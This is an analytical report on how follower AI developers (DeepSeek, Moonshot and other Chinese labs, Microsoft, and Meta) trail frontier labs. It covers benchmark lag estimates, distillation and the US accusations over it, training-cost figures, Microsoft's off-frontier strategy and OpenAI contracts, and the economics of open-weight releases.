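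Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but this probably helps the Chinese companies least. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers move between the leading labs and smaller ones in both directions, and there is no good measure of which side gains more.

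### Better algorithms, and chips used better

The Chinese developers also invent new methods. Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4%, for any one token. Much of the network is divided into 896 "experts", and each token goes to 16 of them, so the model can store a great deal of knowledge with much less computation per token. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, credits this and other changes with getting about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as the previous generation, K2, though this is the company's own figure.

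Newer chips give followers only a small advantage. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so a company that trains four months after a leader pays about 13% less for the same computation. US export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, may remove that advantage. The Chinese developers therefore try to get more from the chips they have, and like the leaders, they now use their own models to help. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out its calculations.

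Epoch AI doubts that companies with little computing power can keep inventing better methods than the leaders, because testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of it. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

### Distillation

Distillation is the only channel that clearly helps followers more than leaders. A follower gives a stronger model many tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error behind those answers.

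DeepSeek showed how little data this can take when it used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It needed about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, that many tokens would cost $200,000. The results, collected by Epoch AI, depended on the size of the model being trained.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
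|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model scored more than four-fifths of R1's score on both tests. The smallest model scored less than half of R1's score on the mathematics test, and on GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

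Two tests are a narrow basis for judging a general-purpose model. Epoch AI, drawing on broader evidence, tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold but less than tenfold. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model also has to train it on its own attempts at solving problems, which takes equipment and computing that distillation doesn't replace.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

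DeepSeek's V3 made many people think that catching up with frontier developers was almost free. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training on text took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

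The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. Denain and Wu put final training runs at only 12% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the research computing behind V3 cost between $24 million and $46 million. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024.

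V3 was efficient, but less so than people concluded when they compared the cost of its final training run with a leader's whole budget. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released five months earlier. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores four points higher and took about a tenth as many operations to train.

Low training-cost figures still spread easily. In November 2025, Moonshot was rumoured to have trained its K2 Thinking model for $4.6 million. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the number wasn't official, TMTPost reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking*.

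### How long the lag is

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones run from three months to ten. Epoch AI published one in October 2025 and another in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer figure for computer security. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested security skills too. The most recent estimate is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

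| Test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capability index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch's capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 if ties don't count) |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's security tests | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's security index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
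| Raschka's timeline, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

The estimated lag depends heavily on how ties are treated. In its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 at 125 points to 126. For 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the last date on which the record holder was not clearly better. A model was clearly better if it scored higher in more than 95% of simulated versions of the index, each calculated from a random resample of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required open-weight models to score higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

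Six months is probably the better summary. Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points, which takes about seven months to cover at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. On this measure, the best open-weight models were almost exactly as far behind the frontier in early 2026 as Google's best model was that summer.

Meta also lowered the average open-weight lag for 2023 to 2025. Its Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024, so the lag disappeared even though no Chinese company had caught up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

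The difference in lag between public and private benchmarks matters more to a customer. Both estimates measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same score, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can more easily tune a model to a test when its questions are public, and public questions can also slip into the training data by accident. Private questions are more like a customer's own work, which the developer has never seen either.

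Artificial Analysis (2026) saw the same pattern in October, when it rebuilt its index so that 60% of it uses private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase may be because the new tests are harder, since Artificial Analysis also added long coding and science tasks. The private results could also slightly exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

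Chinese open-weight models seem particularly weak on long tasks. AISI found that on short security tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On longer exercises it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. The earlier open-weight models AISI tested were six to ten months behind, so the lag had shrunk. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in security at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is for a successor, GLM-5.3, on different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

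Raschka's 93-day lag looks short partly because he measured it soon after Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in late November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight model comes out. If a follower matched a three-month-old model every three months, its lag would grow from three months to six before each release and average four and a half months.

These estimates all compare models that outsiders can test, which often excludes the leaders' best models. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale two months after it announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. A follower that matched Fable 5 four months later would be six months behind the announcement of Mythos Preview, and further behind the day Anthropic finished training it. Followers also hold models back, usually for less obvious reasons. Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro about a month before Moonshot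 published its weights, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than these estimates, but the leaders' unreleased models probably matter more.

### The models of 2026

Kimi K3 came closer to the top than any Chinese open-weight model since R1. At launch, Moonshot admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that it beat the other models Moonshot tested. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind the same two models. Xinhua is Chinese state media, but the ranking it reports matches Moonshot's own admission.

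Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, about a third of Fable 5's price. Input that the model has already processed costs $0.30 per million tokens. Agents resend most of their text at every step, and Moonshot says that more than 90% of input in coding work qualifies for the lower price. At 90%, the average input price is $0.57 per million tokens. American labs also discount repeated text, so the comparison with Fable 5 doesn't change much, but running an agent costs much less than it would at the list price.

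Other developers chose different sizes. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion but uses as few as 8 to 16 billion of them per token, so it needs far less computing than K3 for each answer. Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026) reports that it still scored slightly higher than K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of agents' work in a command-line terminal. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the world's largest open-weight model. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' new index, behind Google's best model at 50 and Claude Opus 5.5, which led with 58.

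Developers use these models a great deal. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the five most-used models on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's figures overstate their share of the whole market because most people who use Claude or ChatGPT go to the supplier directly. The kind of work the models can do may be a better sign of their progress. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

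Staying this close to the leaders is becoming expensive. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek set out in October to raise at least $12 billion. A follower's costs rise with the leaders'. If a follower always spends a tenth of what the leaders spend on training, and the leaders' costs grow 3.5-fold a year, it will be spending what they spend today in less than two years.

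### Suleyman's case against distilled models

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, thinks customers should be wary of cheap Chinese models, and Microsoft trains its own models without distillation. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he told Semafor. Leading labs keep their training data secret, so a company that copies a model's answers can't know what the model's developer prioritized. As Semafor describes the argument, distillation works well for small models with a specific job, but models built on it eventually fall behind on a wide range of general tasks.

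The results on private benchmarks are consistent with this, and so is Moonshot's admission that K3, despite its scores, has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that a company distills from its own larger models have the same weakness. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the larger models they learn from on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

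On the other side, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that, in blind comparisons run by the testing company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps. Suleyman could accept that result because the job is specific. But K3 also tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, which covers whatever users choose to ask. The tie is harder to explain if distilled models do badly on general tasks, although people comparing short answers may not notice weaknesses that would appear in a long project.

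None of this evidence isolates the effect of distillation. Chinese developers also train with less computing and may tune their models more to public tests, and either could produce the same gap. A fair test would compare two models trained with equal computing, one with distilled data and one without. Until someone publishes such a test, the safest reading is that K3 and its rivals are weaker on unfamiliar and long tasks than their public scores suggest, whatever the cause. A buyer can find out how much this matters by testing the models on its own work.

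### Too few chips for customers

A follower with few chips also has to choose between using them to train its next model and using them to answer customers' requests. If it publishes the weights, other companies can answer some of those requests on their own chips. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, handles 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. But those customers pay Fireworks instead of the developer, and the developer has to compete on price with companies that didn't pay to train the model.

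Few customers can run the largest models themselves. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. In practice, most companies would have to rent access to an "open" model of this size, though they could choose between providers.

### The dispute over access

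Followers also depend on the leaders, who can decide what to sell and to whom. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs this way.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024, in breach of the suppliers' terms and "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

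China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

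Distillation is common, as the commerce ministry says, and it isn't illegal in itself, but neither fact answers the charge that the companies broke their suppliers' terms. It is also unclear how much they gained from it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and reports increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. But Epoch AI estimates that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold difference in computing, so it is probably one of several reasons for the followers' progress.

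US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". This is roughly true of companies that rely on distillation alone, since nobody can copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. It is less certain for companies that also develop their own methods.

Restricting access protects the leaders better than accusations do. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, followers couldn't buy its answers. If leading labs released more of their best models this way, followers would probably fall further behind, most of all in the skills the labs restricted. But nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a company that builds on K3 can keep using a model of that quality even if Moonshot never catches up again.

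## Microsoft: from staying months behind to training large models

Microsoft was a follower too, but its contract with OpenAI gave it far better access than DeepSeek or Moonshot could get through an API. Microsoft had little need to train a frontier model, and for years it wasn't entirely free to train one.

### What Microsoft bought and what it gave up

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. Microsoft invested more than $10 billion in exchange for the right to reuse OpenAI's models, as Holmes writes in *Meet MAI-1*. It built them into Copilot, its family of AI assistants, and sold access to them through its cloud, Azure.

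In return, Microsoft agreed not to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system as capable as a person at most mental work, or to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The news site The Decoder reports that the ban would have ended in 2030. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and came to Microsoft from the startup Inflection in March 2024, called the cap on computation "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

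The cap left Microsoft some room to train its own models. Soon after Suleyman arrived, Holmes reported that the company was training an in-house model, MAI-1, large enough to compete with the best models of the time. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Lockwood in *MAI-1*. Much of Microsoft's other work started from other companies' models. It distilled its small Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and made another model by fine-tuning DeepSeek's R1, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

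### Three to six months behind, on purpose

In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that Microsoft was deliberately following the leading AI developers, a strategy he called "off-frontier". Microsoft would wait three to six months after the leaders, then build cheaper models for specific uses. He wanted the company to be "a very tight second" because frontier models take so much capital and building them would only duplicate OpenAI's work. He also called it "absolutely mission-critical" that Microsoft become self-sufficient in AI in the long term. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI boss confirms development of "off-frontier" AI models* quotes the interview.

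In the quoted parts, Suleyman didn't mention the contract's limits as a reason for the strategy, but those limits make it hard to tell how much of it was a choice. A company barred from training the largest models has a strong incentive to explain why it doesn't want to. The cost argument could still be right, and it is easy to quantify.

### What waiting saves

If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of f each year as chips and methods improve, a company that waits d years pays f^(−d) times the original cost.

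If f = 3 and a model costs $1 billion today (both figures are illustrative), the same model will cost 3^(−0.5) × $1 billion, or about $577 million, in six months (d = 0.5). Waiting saves $423 million, so it is worthwhile if six months of leading would have earned the company less than that in profit. Each further month of waiting saves less, which favours a short wait. The first three months save $240 million and the next three save $183 million.

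A company that always follows saves more, because it is also aiming at a cheaper target. Suppose the leaders' spending on each new model grows by a factor g a year. A follower with a lag of d years is reproducing a model that cost the leaders g^(−d) of what they spend on their newest one, and it can do so for f^(−d) of that older model's cost. Its spending as a share of the leaders' is therefore

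g^(−d) × f^(−d) = (fg)^(−d).

With f = 3, g = 2.5 and a six-month lag, this is 7.5^(−0.5), or about 37%. The follower's bill still grows 2.5-fold a year, so after about 13 months it would match what the leaders spend today.

Epoch AI currently estimates g at 3.5. No estimate of f is as good. If methods didn't improve at all, f would be about 1.5, the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, but Microsoft's own results suggest a much higher value. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, trained in August and September 2026, used computing 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently as its predecessor, MAI-Base-1. If the two models are about a year apart, better methods alone would put f in that range.

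| Assumption | f | g | Cost of one model after six months | Permanent follower's share of leaders' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips improve | 1.5 | 3.5 | 82% | 44% |
| Illustrative values | 3 | 2.5 | 58% | 37% |
| Illustrative f, Epoch AI's g | 3 | 3.5 | 58% | 31% |
| Microsoft's lower figure | 6.3 | 3.5 | 40% | 21% |
| Microsoft's higher figure | 12.7 | 3.5 | 28% | 15% |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic as a general rule, because a team that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others already use. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Moonshot's K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months on about 9% of the computing. If that were the general trend, f would be above 120.

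Companies also differ greatly in efficiency at any one time. The coding startup Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million. These comparisons are based on scores for predicting text, and Magic didn't have to turn the result into a finished product. But if the figures are roughly right, a follower's costs depend at least as much on which methods it knows as on how long it waits.

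The formula leaves out most of what a follower can lose. A late model sells for less, because the price of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. After six months, the model would sell for between 32% and 45% of the original price, but training it would still cost 58% of the original training cost if f is 3. Part of the fall in price reflects cheaper inference, so profit per sale wouldn't drop as far. Even so, a company that depends on selling its models could lose more than it saves by waiting. Customers who leave for a better model may also not come back.

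For a company with Anthropic's sales, $423 million is only slightly more than 1% of six months' revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Denain and Wu's ratios suggest that the research behind a $1 billion run costs $4 billion to $10 billion. If that research became cheaper at the same rate, waiting would save $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion, or 5% to 12% of that revenue. A leader could easily lose that much by waiting if its customers cared about having the best model.

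The formula also assumes that the lag stays the same. If it grows from six months to twelve, the follower's share of the leaders' spending falls from 37% to 13%, which looks like a saving but only reflects that the company is further behind. The lag could grow because a team that never trains at the frontier gets less practice at it, or because the leaders use their models to speed up their research.

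### Why following was comfortable for Microsoft

Microsoft avoided most of these losses because its customers didn't have to wait for Microsoft's own models. Copilot users in 2025 got a model from OpenAI regardless of how far Microsoft's research had progressed. Microsoft therefore lost almost no sales by training its own models six months later, so nearly any saving from the delay made it worthwhile.

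Suleyman still made this argument a year later. "There's actually an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier," he told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*. He explained that Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models in its products and its own development work. Albergotti thought this contained "a generous serving of cope", since Suleyman surely wanted to lead, but agreed that the access helped Microsoft's researchers stay close to the frontier at lower cost.

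Any company can rent a frontier model while it trains a cheaper one, but Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models, including research models that OpenAI never released, and to the confidential methods behind them. It also made money when OpenAI did well, because it held a stake worth about $135 billion in October 2025 and OpenAI was paying it for computing. Without such a contract, a company that copied the off-frontier strategy would pay its supplier's margin while it waited and would have to work out the methods itself.

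### The contracts of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft was preparing to depend less on OpenAI before it was free to do so. While the two companies were renegotiating, Suleyman told staff at a meeting that Microsoft would make "significant investments" in its own chip cluster, according to a leaked account in Briefly's *Microsoft to spend heavily to build its own AI chip cluster*.

The new contract came on 28 October 2025. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, according to OpenAI's announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025). If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would face computation limits, but these were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right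 of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing supplier.

Nine days later Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team, with the former Inflection researcher Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he said it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models.

The two companies amended the contract again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) sets out the amended terms.

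| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, lasting to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may sell its API | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continues | Ends |

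OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, so Willison concludes that the clause tying the contract to AGI "is now dead". The change made the deal more predictable, since neither side had to worry about when someone would declare that AGI had arrived.

Microsoft lost its exclusivity over OpenAI's models, so Amazon and other clouds could sell them too. It kept its licence and no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI. Using OpenAI's models in its own products is therefore cheaper for Microsoft than for any other customer, because its main remaining expense is the computing needed to run them. This means that avoiding a supplier's margin can't be Microsoft's main reason for replacing them with its own models.

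### The MAI models and their prices

In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own under the name MAI. The main language model, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and that people preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.6's in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks. Opus 4.6 was four months old, so on these tests Microsoft was about as far behind as Suleyman had said it should be.

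The smaller models probably matter more to Microsoft's costs. *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) describes how the company replaced general-purpose models in particular products, in many cases saving 50% to 90% of the cost of chips. PowerPoint now uses an MAI image model that costs up to 84% less to run than OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. A voice model for call centres saves up to 89%. Microsoft also trained a small coding model further on Excel tasks, until it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common ones. That model runs on older chips, which leaves the newest ones free for harder work.

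Microsoft doesn't need its own model to be good at everything. In its security product, MDASH, a small MAI model handles up to 90% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10%. If the small model cost a tenth as much per task as the large one, this split would cost 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19% as much as using the large model for every task. The large model would then account for more than half of the bill, which limits how much Microsoft could save by making the small one even cheaper.

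On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released seven more models, mostly advertised on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) makes these comparisons:

| Microsoft model | Compared with | Quality | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | equal | 65% |
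| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | higher | less than 2% per task |

The 5% figure is probably based on the cost of finished tasks, not on token prices alone. If MAI Code 2 costs 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% as much as Opus 5.5, then Opus must cost eight times as much as Sol. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Eight times that would be $16 and $80, well above the price of Anthropic's larger Fable 5. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens each model uses and on which tasks Microsoft chose.

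Quality also depends on the task. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, the engineer Aleinikov (2026) points to a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding test. A customer with many short, routine edits could save a great deal with MAI Code 2. But on long agent tasks, where errors accumulate, a model that is 4% worse on average may cost more overall.

### MAI-Base-2 and the comparison with GPT-5.6

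Microsoft's largest model so far is MAI-Base-2, which it announced on 15 October 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them per token. It is a base model, meaning it has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the post-training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Microsoft plans to build its next generation of models on it.

The training run took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, twice as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1. It used about 14.6 million chip-hours, five times DeepSeek's figure for V3, and the chips were much faster. At an assumed rental price of $3 to $5 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $44 million to $73 million. Adding the cost of experiments and unreleased models, estimated using Denain and Wu's ratios, would bring the computing bill to between $190 million and $730 million.

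Some of the efficiency came from using the chips better. Like Kimi K3, MAI-Base-2 is divided into "experts", and chips sit idle when some experts get more work than others. Microsoft raised the share of the chips' capacity that the expert layers use from 24% to 35% by balancing the load and managing memory better. It used part of its efficiency gains to train a bigger model rather than cut costs, the opposite of what the off-frontier strategy recommended.

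On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told employees that the new base model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing OpenAI had used. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品* (2026) relays the remarks from Business Insider. Suleyman based the comparison on private tests and on technical information about OpenAI's models. Microsoft has that information because it is OpenAI's partner as well as its competitor, so hardly anyone outside the two companies could have made the same comparison.

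A public number followed five weeks later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their base models by perplexity. A model reads text it hasn't seen in training and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower score is better.

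With OpenAI's permission, Suleyman reported scores of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 and 0.878 for MAI-Base-1 on OpenAI's test set. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 44% and 42%, respectively. Both companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way, so their scores are directly comparable. Suleyman described MAI-Base-2 as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026).

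"In the same ballpark" is weaker than what Suleyman told employees in October. The private tests may have covered other kinds of text, on which Microsoft's model did better. But if the model had also clearly won on OpenAI's test set, he would have had good reason to say so. A near tie is the safer reading, and it would still be a considerable achievement with a quarter of the computing.

Microsoft also compared its model with one that OpenAI had already replaced. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July (Tuck School of Business, *Tuck AI Brief*, 2026), about 14 weeks before Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cost 64% less per task. OpenAI's newest base models have log-perplexities below 0.8, one of them about 0.76.

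Even if two base models tied exactly, the finished products might not be equally good. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. Microsoft has much less experience than OpenAI with post-training at this scale, so its lag in finished models is probably longer than 14 weeks. It has begun training much larger models, but in late 2026 it is still behind by roughly the distance Suleyman recommended in April 2025, or somewhat more.

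### Reasons for changing course

Cheaper inference is the best-documented reason for Microsoft to have its own models. If a feature cost $100 million a year to run, a model that cut that cost by 84% would recoup $50 million in development costs in about seven months. Few companies have products large enough to save that much, but Microsoft has several.

These savings come from small models for specific jobs, though, and a company can make those without first training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Microsoft, for example, built Decision-1.1, which makes quick choices inside other software, on Google's open-weight Gemma 4, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. A large model could still help indirectly, because the easiest way to improve a small model is to distill a stronger one. Microsoft has ruled out distilling other labs' models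 for the MAI family, so if it keeps to that rule, it needs a strong model of its own to distill.

Microsoft says the rule is about control, much as Suleyman does in his case against distilled models, and calls its training data "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade". Microsoft AI's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) describes a strict version of the rule for pre-training, under which Microsoft used no text generated by language models and tried to remove such text from the data it collected. Business customers who worry about copyright or hidden behaviour may pay for that assurance. But the policy doesn't cover everything Microsoft sells. Microsoft can't trace the data behind Gemma 4 or the OpenAI models in Copilot, and its Phi models learned from GPT-4 and GPT-5.

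The October 2025 contract suggests another motive, which Microsoft doesn't mention. The contract's limits on computation applied to models that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's intellectual property. Models built without it would be easier to keep outside those limits and out of any later dispute over ownership. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, so avoiding it costs money, and Microsoft presumably expects something valuable in return.

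Bargaining power explains less of what has happened so far. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* argues that Microsoft can now move its products and some customers to its own models, while OpenAI would struggle to replace the Microsoft services that ChatGPT runs on. That seems right, but Microsoft signed both new contracts before it released MAI-Thinking-1, and it got those terms through its stake, data centres and existing rights. Its own models will help more in the next negotiation, when it has to decide what access to OpenAI's models after 2032 is worth.

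The remaining reason, independence, seems to best explain why Microsoft trained a model as large as MAI-Base-2. Suleyman argues that every business must assume that any model it depends on "could disappear" because of a security incident, a disagreement with the supplier or a political conflict. He recommends building products so that one model can replace another. Most companies can do this by keeping two suppliers, which costs far less than training a model. Microsoft could too, but it would then depend on companies that also compete with it in office software, coding tools and cloud services.

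A licence gives only limited protection against this. If OpenAI ran out of money or stopped sharing new models, Microsoft could keep running the ones it had, but they would soon fall behind. Under the 2025 terms, its rights to OpenAI's research methods end by 2030, and its rights to the models end in 2032. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that it would take several years to build a team that works at the frontier. Microsoft started in 2025, which gives the team until 2032 to succeed while the company can still fall back on OpenAI's models.

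## Meta: from free models to an attempt to lead

Meta had no licence like Microsoft's and trained its own general-purpose models, called Llama. From February 2023 it let other people download them for free. It now keeps its best models closed, and it expects capital expenditure of at least $135 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

### Why Meta gave its models away

Meta depends on advertising, which brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). AI models complement that business, and a company usually gains when its complements become cheaper.

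Suppose a small shop has $100 a month for advertising and spends $40 making ads and $60 showing them on Instagram. If free models cut the cost of making the ads to $5, the shop can spend $95 on Instagram, and Meta earns 58% more from it without selling any AI. Cheap models also help people make more videos and posts, which gives Meta more places to show ads. The same fall in prices hurts companies whose main business is selling models.

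Meta pays for the training, but anyone who sells a complementary product benefits, including other companies that sell advertising. Giving models away therefore makes sense only if Meta's share of the benefit is large and nobody else would release similar models for free.

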